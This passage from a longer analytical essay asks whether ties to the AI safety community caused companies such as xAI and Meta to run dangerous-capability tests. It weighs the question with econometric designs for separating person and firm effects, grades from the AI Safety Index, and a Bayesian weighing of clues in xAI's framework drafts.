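Outside events that affect many companies at once are the other main difficulty. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding, because people with ties to one another also tend to share surroundings that affect them all. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. California and the European Union then added legal duties. Most recently, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according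 to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the companies comply, all of them will have outsiders checking their safety work from January, and it will be even harder to find a company without such checks to compare them with.

### An invented example with ten companies

Suppose five developers are strongly tied and all of them test. Another five are weakly tied, and three of them test. Two of those three have an adviser from the safety community. The raw gap in testing rates is 100% minus 60%, or 40 percentage points.

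A careful researcher may drop the two companies with advisers as contaminated. That leaves three weakly tied developers, one of which tests, and widens the gap to 67 points. This result depends on the assumption that, without their advisers, the two dropped companies would have tested at the same rate as the other three.

It is better to ask what the pair might have done alone and work out each answer:

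| Treatment of the pair | Weakly tied developers that test | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both would have tested anyway | 3 of 5 (60%) | 40 points |
| One would have tested anyway | 2 of 5 (40%) | 60 points |
| Neither would have tested | 1 of 5 (20%) | 80 points |
| Dropped from the comparison | 1 of 3 (33%) | 67 points |

The gap without the advisers is between 40 and 80 points. The company's own ties account for the 40 points observed, and spillover through the advisers adds between 0 and 40. Dropping the pair gives a gap of 67 points, which is inside this range, but gives no reason to prefer that figure to the others. It is 27 points too high if spillover adds nothing, and 13 too low if it adds the full 40.

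The error is more likely to overstate the gap than understate it, because companies that are open to testing are more likely to seek advisers. In the example with twenty companies, half would test regardless of what the advisers do, so the true gap between them and a strongly tied group that always tests is 50 percentage points. After the researcher drops the companies with advisers, the measured gap is 68 points. Statisticians call the link a collider because two other factors affect it, in this case the company's openness and the community's interest in the company. Keeping only the companies without a link selects those that were less open or that the community had ignored, so they don't represent the rest well.

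Shalizi and Thomas suggest bounds as one response to the problem, but leave the details to later research. Bounds need fewer assumptions because they give a range instead of a single figure, but the bounds here still need some. One assumption is that an adviser never makes a company test less, which is reasonable unless having an adviser makes the company feel that it has done enough. Another is that the remaining weakly tied developer tests entirely on its own initiative. If it copied its tests from a competitor's system card, it might not have tested on its own either, and the upper limit rises to 100 points.

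Facts about timing can narrow the range. If one company in the pair was already testing before its adviser arrived, as Meta was, it would presumably have tested without the adviser. The last two possibilities for the pair then reduce to one, and the range shrinks to between 40 and 60 points. An hour spent checking dates would help more here than a more elaborate statistical method.

None of this shows that the ties cause the gap. With only ten companies, chance could plausibly explain it. If ties made no difference and two of the ten happened not to test, both would fall in the weakly tied group 22% of the time. The five strongly tied developers may also not have decided independently. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas had people copy the choice of a random neighbour, in a network where similar people tended to have ties. The choices soon correlated with a trait that had no influence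 on them, and the correlation later reversed. Similarly, one strongly tied developer may have begun testing and the others, who knew its staff, may have followed.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes a comparison of AI developers twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. It also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, using a fixed standard rather than a curve. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

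Meta and xAI both got a D in the previous edition (winter 2025). Meta rose to 1.32 points on a scale where an A is worth 4, which put it fourth. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh with 0.65 points, an F. For the first time since the index began, xAI also did not return the survey. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) led with Anthropic's first place, which it earned with only a C+.

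Meta and xAI both had links to the safety community and started from the same grade, but their grades then moved in opposite directions. This is at least a reason not to treat every link as equal. Meta had recently put Wang in charge of its AI work, with power over releases, while xAI's adviser could only make recommendations and the company had lost most of its known safety staff.

But the fall in xAI's grade is poor evidence about those departures. For the testing part of the index, the institute used the Grok 4.1 card from November 2025, before Mu announced that he was leaving. It did not use the fuller Grok 4.20 card, which xAI had published eight weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The experts therefore saw an entry that specified no outside testing and did not mention the new audit for misbehaviour. For Meta, they had the up-to-date report on Muse Spark, but two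 weeks after AFP's story, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) was already covering the newer Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1.

### Which uses of the ranking survive

Someone deciding whose model to buy, or which company to inspect first, needs to know what each company does. It doesn't matter to them whether Meta tests because of Wang, the law or its own older habits. Links between people therefore barely affect the index's usefulness for these decisions, or for embarrassing a company into doing better.

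The exception is when a linked person also wrote or ran the test. One indicator in the index is a dashboard of six safety benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, and Hendrycks is an author of the dashboard. It includes MASK, the honesty test, and a set of hazardous virology questions from VCT that a model ought to refuse. Lower scores are better. On the VCT questions, Grok 4.3 scored 43.9, close to Claude Opus 4.7 at 42.3 and much better than GPT-5.5 at 84.0. The other five models scored above 98. On MASK, though, only two of the eight models did worse than Grok.

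Grok's good score reflects a real improvement if Hendrycks convinced xAI to make it refuse dangerous virology questions, but overstates its safety if xAI trained it on questions very like his. Either way, the dashboard can hardly have changed the ranking. It is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would account for about 2% of the total. xAI also got an F in that domain anyway, partly because people had used Grok to make sexualised images of minors.

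The institute also lists Scale AI among the outside testers of Muse Spark, even though Meta owns a large stake in Scale AI. The institute notes, however, that Meta did not specify whether its testers were financially independent.

The links do much more damage when someone uses the index to explain why companies test. Take the grades for risk assessment, the domain closest to dangerous capability evaluations:

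| Group | Grades for risk assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Strongly tied | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C+ |
| Weakly tied, with a known link | Meta D+, xAI D- |
| Weakly tied, with no established link | Z.ai F, Alibaba Cloud F, DeepSeek F, Mistral F |

Of the six weakly tied companies, only Meta and xAI, the two with well-known links, avoided an F. Two companies picked at random from the six would be that pair one time in fifteen. The pattern fits the idea that people bring testing with them. But three of the other four companies are Chinese and work under different rules, and the English-language press would be less likely to report links there. The fourth, Mistral, has far less money than Meta or xAI.

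The bounds from the invented example apply here too. With a C+ worth 2.3 points, a D+ worth 1.3 and a D- worth 0.7, the strongly tied companies average 2.3 and the weakly tied ones about 0.3, a gap of 2.0 points. If Meta and xAI would both have got an F without their links, the gap would be 2.3. So if the links lowered no one's grade, they narrowed the gap by at most about a third of a grade point, and this objection does not undermine the claim that strongly tied companies do better. It does threaten the sceptic's claim, because if Meta and xAI would both have got an F, no weakly tied company in the index would have earned a passing grade for testing without help from the community. That assumption is probably too harsh on Meta, given its earlier trials, but nobody can rule it out for xAI.

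The overall scores have a different weakness as evidence about ties, because some of the indicators measure ties directly. Companies can earn credit for funding outside safety researchers, giving them access to models and mentoring them, so a company with strong ties will do well on these indicators almost by definition. The experts said that the three leaders scored above the rest on existential safety only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The experts also have ties of their own: David Krueger initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023, and Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Such ties are reasonable in a panel that judges safety work, but a researcher who wants to know whether ties produce testing should use the individual test records instead of the overall score.

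## How could one person's effect be measured?

Economists have tried to measure what individual workers, managers and scientists contribute by following people between employers or by studying what happens after someone leaves. Neither method works well yet for AI companies, because few people have moved and most of them arrived or left at the same time as others. The best public evidence of Hendrycks's effect is still the wording of xAI's documents, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the clues in them.

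### Separating workers from firms

A firm with high average pay may pay everyone generously, or it may employ people who would earn well anywhere. The same ambiguity arises at an AI company that tests its models thoroughly, since the cause may be the company or someone who works there. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, separated the two for pay. Without its terms for overall averages, their equation is

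y_it = x_it β + θ_i + ψ_J(i,t) + ε_it

Here y_it is the logarithm of worker i's pay in year t. x_it is the set of facts about the worker that change over time, such as experience, and β is how much each one affects pay. The worker effect, θ_i, is the part of pay that worker i takes to every job. J(i,t) is the firm that employs worker i in year t, so ψ_J(i,t) is the firm effect, the amount that firm adds to anyone's pay. ε_it is the part of pay that the other terms don't explain.

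People who change jobs make the separation possible. When a worker moves from firm A to firm B, θ_i stays the same, so her pay changes by ψ_B − ψ_A, plus the change in ε and any effect of a change in experience. If nobody ever joined or left firm A, its high pay could be due to either the firm or its staff. Firms A and B can be compared even if they share no workers, as long as some people have moved between A and C and others between C and B. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, call firms joined by such chains a connected set.

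Abowd and colleagues used data on more than a million French workers and over 500,000 firms. Differences between workers affected pay more than differences between firms did. They also explained about 90% of the pay differences between industries, which means that high-paying industries paid more mainly because of whom they employed.

A researcher could replace pay with a measure of testing, but the model's assumptions suit safety advisers badly. It requires ε to be unrelated to who works where. Companies that have always tested may attract safety specialists without violating this assumption, but a company that hires one because it is about to start testing does violate it. Abowd and colleagues called this kind of problem clearly important and left it for later work. The model also adds the person's effect to the company's, so it assumes that a person makes the same difference everywhere,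 although an adviser who can only recommend presumably has more effect where the chief executive listens. Bonhomme and colleagues point out that the model also assumes a worker's previous employer doesn't affect her pay in the new job. With the same assumption, a study of testing couldn't examine its main question, whether people take methods from Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety to their next company.

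### Managers who changed firms

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, came closer to the question about advisers, because they studied what firms did instead of what they paid. From records of top executives at large American firms between 1969 and 1999, they picked out slightly over 500 managers who had worked for at least two firms, with three years or more at each. These managers had worked at about 600 firms. With j for the firm and t for the year, the equation is

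y_jt = α_t + γ_j + βX_jt + λ_CEO + λ_CFO + λ_Others + ε_jt

The outcome y_jt is a policy of firm j in year t, such as the number of companies it bought. The year effect α_t covers anything that affected all firms that year, and the firm effect γ_j covers whatever is constant about the firm. X_jt stands for changing facts about the firm, such as its size and profits, and β is their influence on the outcome. The three λ terms are the effects of individual chief executives, finance chiefs and other top managers, and ε_jt is the part of the outcome that the other terms don't explain.

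Adding the managers to the model increased the share of variation it explained by an average of more than four percentage points, after an adjustment for the number of variables. The share rose from 25% to 36% for acquisitions, but only from 39% to 41% for debt. Individual managers apparently mattered much more for some decisions than for others, and the same may be true of safety staff.

Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether managers behaved similarly when they moved to a new firm. If a manager's first firm made one more acquisition a year than the model predicted, his second firm tended to make about half an extra acquisition a year. The link disappeared when they repeated the calculation using the three years before he arrived at the second firm. This makes it less likely that the second firm was already changing course when it hired him. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that the board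 could still have decided on the change beforehand and waited for the new manager before starting. They write that firms do not choose executives at random and that their study does not estimate a causal effect.

It would be useful to check which tests an AI company used in the years before a person joined. If Meta had started using a newcomer's favourite test a year before hiring her, she could hardly have introduced it as an employee. This check cannot identify cases where a company first decided to test and then hired someone to do it.

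### When few people move

Suppose m workers move from firm A to firm B, and a researcher sees each of them once at each firm. The average change in their pay estimates ψ_B − ψ_A, but it also includes chance changes in ε. If each ε is independent with variance σ², the chance part has variance 2σ²/m. A researcher who wants to know how much firms differ from one another then gets

measured variance = true variance + 2σ²/m

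If the true variance and σ² are both 1, the measured variance is 3 with a single mover, three times the true value, and 1.1 with twenty movers. Adding thousands more pairs of firms does not reduce this bias if each pair shares only one mover, because the errors are squared and cannot cancel out.

This is called limited mobility bias, and it is large in practice. In estimates for five countries by Bonhomme and colleagues, firm effects seemed to explain 12% to 24% of the variation in pay before a correction for the bias, and 5% to 17% after it. When a firm's effect is overestimated, its workers' effects are underestimated, so the bias also distorts estimates of which workers are employed at which firms. In three of the five countries, high-wage workers seemed less likely to work at high-wage firms until the correction reversed the result. Bonhomme and colleagues recommend removing some movers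 and recalculating to see how much the result depends on the number of movers.

*Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) agrees that the bias is severe but argues that mixed-effects methods avoid it. These methods treat the individual effects as draws from a common distribution, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average. With hundreds of thousands of workers, researchers can estimate that distribution from the data. There are perhaps a dozen known safety specialists at weakly tied AI companies, so a researcher studying them would have to assume most of the distribution.

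### Deaths and resignations

An exit can be more informative than an arrival if its timing has nothing to do with the work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, used the sudden deaths of 112 eminent scientists and followed 5,267 of their coauthors at American medical schools. For nearly all of them they found a similar researcher whose own eminent coauthor had not died, matched on career age, past output and the history of the collaboration. Their equation is

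E[y_jt | X_ijt] = exp(β₀ + β₁ AFTER DEATH_it + f(AGE_jt) + δ_t + γ_ij)

The left side is the expected output of coauthor j in year t, given the facts X_ijt about the pair. Output y_jt means publications, weighted by how often articles in the same journal are cited. On the right, β₀ is a constant, and AFTER DEATH_it changes from 0 to 1 in the year after eminent scientist i dies. The function f(AGE_jt) adjusts for the coauthor's career stage, δ_t for the calendar year, and γ_ij for anything about the pair that stays constant over time. The coefficient β₁ represents the effect of the death. Because the right side is an exponential, the death changes expected output by the proportion exp(β₁) − 1.

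Coauthors' output fell by about 8% after an eminent scientist died. The fall was smaller but still significant when the researchers left out papers written with the scientist. It was larger for coauthors who worked on closely related subjects. It was no larger when the scientist had sat on funding panels, which suggests the coauthors had lost a source of ideas more than a source of favours. The decline became statistically significant only three to four years after the death, and output showed no sign of recovery.

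The team started with 248 deaths and excluded 136 that colleagues could have anticipated. Colleagues who expect a scientist to die can look for new partners beforehand, so the drop measured after the death understates the loss.

A resignation has the same problem and a worse one, because the reason for leaving may also affect the outcome. An adviser might resign because the company has decided to test less. The decline in testing that follows is then wrongly attributed to his departure, when the company's decision caused both.

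*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found that firms' policies varied no more than usual after a chief executive left because of an outside cause, but changed by abnormally large amounts after other departures. An earlier version, which Fee and colleagues summarised in *Managers Who Lack Style* (posted by Small, 2011), covered 8,615 firms and counted deaths, ill health and, in part of the analysis, normal retirements as outside causes. The result counts against Bertrand and Schoar's idea that managers impose their own style on a firm. It does not show that managers are unimportant, because a board that loses a chief executive for an outside reason may look for a similar one, while a board that wants a new direction looks for someone different. Fee and colleagues found larger changes where the board probably had more candidates to choose from, which fits this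 explanation.

Ba's dismissal of Kim is a poor natural experiment for the same reason. By Kim's account, Ba ended the safety project and dismissed Kim at the same time, so any later decline in that work could be due to the project ending rather than to Kim's absence.

Hendrycks's resignation in November 2026 is a somewhat better case. If he gave up his posts to campaign against Anthropic, his reason had little to do with how xAI was testing Grok. But he could have planned the move for months, and former colleagues can still call him. He also resigned about six weeks before the White House deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, so xAI's testing may well change in early 2027 whether or not his absence matters. The decline among the scientists' coauthors was slow, so a system card from spring 2027 would probably be too early to show much.

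### What these designs could do for xAI and Meta

Hendrycks advised xAI from its launch, so there is no earlier period to compare. In Bertrand and Schoar's equation, xAI's firm effect and his personal effect would both be present in every year until he left, so the data would give only their sum. If xAI scored 6 on some scale of testing, the company could be responsible for all 6 points, or Hendrycks could be responsible for 5 of them, and the data would fit both equally well. For this reason, Bertrand and Schoar left out managers they saw at only one firm.

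His other posts are of limited use for measuring his effect, because Scale AI prepares data rather than competing to build the largest models, and the dates of his reported role at Meta are unclear. Bonhomme and colleagues describe a variant of the pay model for banks and borrowers, in which a firm can have loans from several banks at once. This variant would suit an adviser with several clients, since a researcher could compare the companies he advised in a given year with those he did not. It would require data on many advisers with overlapping clients.

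Meta had run uplift trials and published a framework before June 2025, so a researcher can measure how its testing changed and subtract the change at a similar company. In an invented example, Meta followed 4 of 10 good testing practices before the newcomers arrived and 9 after, while Amazon went from 5 to 7 over the same period. The newcomers' estimated effect at Meta is (9 − 4) − (7 − 5) = 3 practices. Subtracting Amazon's change removes whatever affected both companies equally, which may include California's new law.

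The 3 practices would still be the combined effect of everything that changed only at Meta. Alexandr Wang, Summer Yue and Zifan Wang arrived within about three months of one another, while the company was setting up a new division and spending billions on it. Meta did not replace its framework until the following April, so there is no version from between their arrivals to help identify what each person added. If Yue had arrived a year after Alexandr Wang, a framework from the months between would have made it much easier to separate their effects.

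When only one company receives the newcomers, its improvement could also be due to chance. Suppose a researcher compares Meta with eight other developers and finds that Meta's testing improved the most. If the newcomers made no difference and every company had the same prospects, Meta would still come first one time in nine, or 11%. The researcher can lower that figure only by adding more companies, not by gathering more detail about Meta.

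A researcher could make some progress by studying individual tests instead of companies. Song and colleagues used matched pairs to study patents, and the same method could pair MASK, which Yue and her colleague Cristina Menghini co-wrote, with an equally old and popular honesty test by people unconnected to them, to see which Meta adopted first. A general increase in testing would make Meta more likely to adopt both, so if Meta consistently adopted the newcomers' own tests first, that would be fairly good evidence that the newcomers chose them. It would not show that Meta tested more because of the newcomers, and Meta has named so few outside tests that one or two could decide the result.

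### Weighing a documentary clue

Since these designs cannot yet isolate Hendrycks's effect, the clues in xAI's documents carry most of the weight. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the clue if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the other is true. A probability equals its odds divided by one plus those odds.

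For example, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) gave the experts' average score on VCT before the VCT paper was public. One explanation is a private channel, in which someone with access to the unpublished results passed them to xAI. The other is public adoption, in which xAI found everything in published sources. Suppose the early appearance of the score is ten times as likely under a private channel as under public adoption, say 50% against 5%. Someone who began with even odds would then have odds of 10 to 1 in favor of a private channel, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

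The ratio of ten is only an illustration, and nobody has measured it. It may be too low, because an exact unpublished score is hard to get from public sources. But the results could have appeared in a talk or an online draft that has since vanished, so the ratio is not unlimited. The answer also depends on where one starts:

| Probability before the clue | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 30 |
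| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 43% | 71% | 88% |
| 50% | 75% | 91% | 97% |
| 80% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

If someone passed the score on privately, it need not have been Hendrycks. SecureBio, which led the work on VCT, also had the score and could equally well have shared it. The clue is about equally likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the clue barely changes the odds between them.

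MASK separates them better. Ren and colleagues list sixteen authors, nine from the Center for AI Safety and seven from Scale AI, and none from SecureBio. xAI's first draft cited the paper under an earlier title before it came out. Suppose that this had a 30% chance if Hendrycks was the source and a 3% chance otherwise. These figures are as invented as the earlier ones:

| Source of the unpublished material | At the start | After the VCT clue | After the MASK clue |
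| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks | 25% | 45.5% | 89% |
| SecureBio | 25% | 45.5% | 9% |
| None (public sources only) | 50% | 9% | 2% |

The VCT clue nearly rules out public sources but leaves Hendrycks and SecureBio equally likely. The MASK clue then separates them. The final 89% is too high for Hendrycks himself because the table leaves out other routes to xAI from the Center or Scale. Any of the other fifteen authors could have shared the paper, and Kim had come to xAI from Scale the year before. If those people account for half of the 89%, Hendrycks is left with about 45%.

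An analyst can also easily count the same clue twice. xAI repeated the VCT scores in its second draft ten days later, but a company would copy its own text whatever the original source, so the repetition has a ratio of 1. The utility tests are only partly new evidence, since one person may have sent xAI several of the Center's papers together. Multiplying by ten for each paper would assume that each reached xAI independently and would produce far too much confidence.

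### What would have happened without him

How much difference Hendrycks made depends on whether another adviser, the law or competitors' practice would have led the company to do similar testing without him, how much later, and how good that testing would have been. Even if he definitely supplied a test, he may have made little difference, because the company might have got the same one elsewhere a month later.

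A simple formula separates the gain from having tests sooner and the gain from having better ones. Let q₁ be the quality of testing with the adviser, starting at time t₁, and q₀ the quality of the replacement, starting later at t₀. By a later date T, his contribution is

q₀(t₀ − t₁) + (q₁ − q₀)(T − t₁)

The first part is the value of starting early, and the second is the value of testing better. Suppose his tests rate 0.6 out of 1, the replacements would have rated 0.5 (q₀) and come six months later, and the period is 24 months. His contribution is 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 24 = 5.4. Crediting him with all the testing would give 0.6 × 24 = 14.4, nearly three times as much. If no replacement would have come, q₀ is zero and he deserves the full 14.4.

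xAI would probably have found most of its biology exams in competitors' publications anyway. OpenAI's o1 card had already covered nearly the same list, and so did its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published fifteen days after xAI's first draft. By 2026 a company could also license such tests from SecureBio. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio also measured experts' scores and assessed models before release.

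The skill of running the tests well is harder to replace. For example, OpenAI's deep research model could search the internet, so it might have looked up the answers to public tests. OpenAI therefore worked on blocking the relevant sites and wrote new questions that had never been online. A company that only copied the list of tests could have missed this problem.

Ho and Berg's work suggests that automatically graded exams made up roughly 40% of biological testing at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Exams are the easiest part of testing to replace, so an adviser who only recommends exams is fairly replaceable. An adviser who taught the staff to run uplift trials would be much harder to replace, but xAI has not reported any such trials.

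The law would have produced something more like the framework xAI adopted in June 2026, which names no tests. If regulators had been the only influence from the beginning, xAI might have promised regular assessments without saying which tests it would use.

The table gives rough judgements about xAI, which internal records could overturn:

| What xAI did | Likely replacement | Delay | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
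| Drafted a framework, February 2025 | Its promise at the Seoul summit | Probably none | Similar, perhaps with fewer numbers |
| Chose VCT, WMDP and BioLP-bench | OpenAI's published tests, or SecureBio | Weeks or months | Similar |
| Chose MASK and the utility tests | Another adviser close to the Center | Months, or never | Perhaps a different honesty test |
| Published test results, August 2025 | California's law, from January 2026 | About five months | Probably less detail on named tests |

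The first row is the best supported, because at least five of the twelve developers with frameworks in METR's count had no established link to the safety community through an individual. If Hendrycks made a distinctive contribution, it is more likely to be in the third row, since OpenAI's deep research card includes neither MASK nor the utility tests. But xAI later dropped the utility tests and set a very lenient limit on MASK, so even this contribution may have had little effect on what the company did.

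How replaceable an adviser is also depends on whether one counts the loss to his colleagues or to the company. Inside Higher Ed describes a study of the deaths of 452 leading life scientists. Their collaborators published less afterwards, but newcomers entered their fields, and many of the newcomers' papers became influential. If an adviser leaves xAI, the staff who relied on him may do worse while the company finds other help. The new people might even improve testing if an eminent adviser had made his colleagues reluctant to try tests other than his own, but there is no evidence that this happened at xAI.

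### Records that would help most

Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence for tracing where the tests came from. xAI's two public drafts already contain the same tests, but earlier internal versions would show whether VCT and MASK were added before or after the researchers sent their results to AI companies. SecureBio may be able to help without xAI's cooperation, because it should know when the results were sent and who at xAI received them.

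The published frameworks do not name their authors, but an ordinary document history would show who made each change and when. xAI also said in its first draft that it intended to appoint "risk owners" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Their names and appointment dates would show who was responsible for testing, and whether anyone was before the August framework. If an employee had listed the same tests before Hendrycks commented on the draft, Hendrycks probably had little influence on that part.

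Test logs would show what the company did, which can differ from what it wrote. A useful log records the date, the exact version of the model, the person who ran the test, the settings and the number of attempts. The settings matter because, for example, xAI offers Grok 4.20 as a single agent and as several agents working together, and the two may score differently. Comparing logs from before and after a departure would show whether the remaining staff tried as hard to draw out the model's abilities, even if the system card listed the same tests. The logs would also show whether the company had the results when it decided to release the model.

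Interviews are the only way to learn about advice that nobody wrote down and alternatives that the company considered. They are also the least reliable of these records, since advisers have reason to remember being influential and companies have reason to remember deciding for themselves. An interviewer should question people separately and ask what they remember before showing them any documents. Narrow questions work best, such as which tests xAI would have used in February 2025 without the Center's papers. Azoulay and colleagues used interviews in this limited way, asking a scientist's former collaborators for the cause of death in the ten cases where an obituary did not give it.
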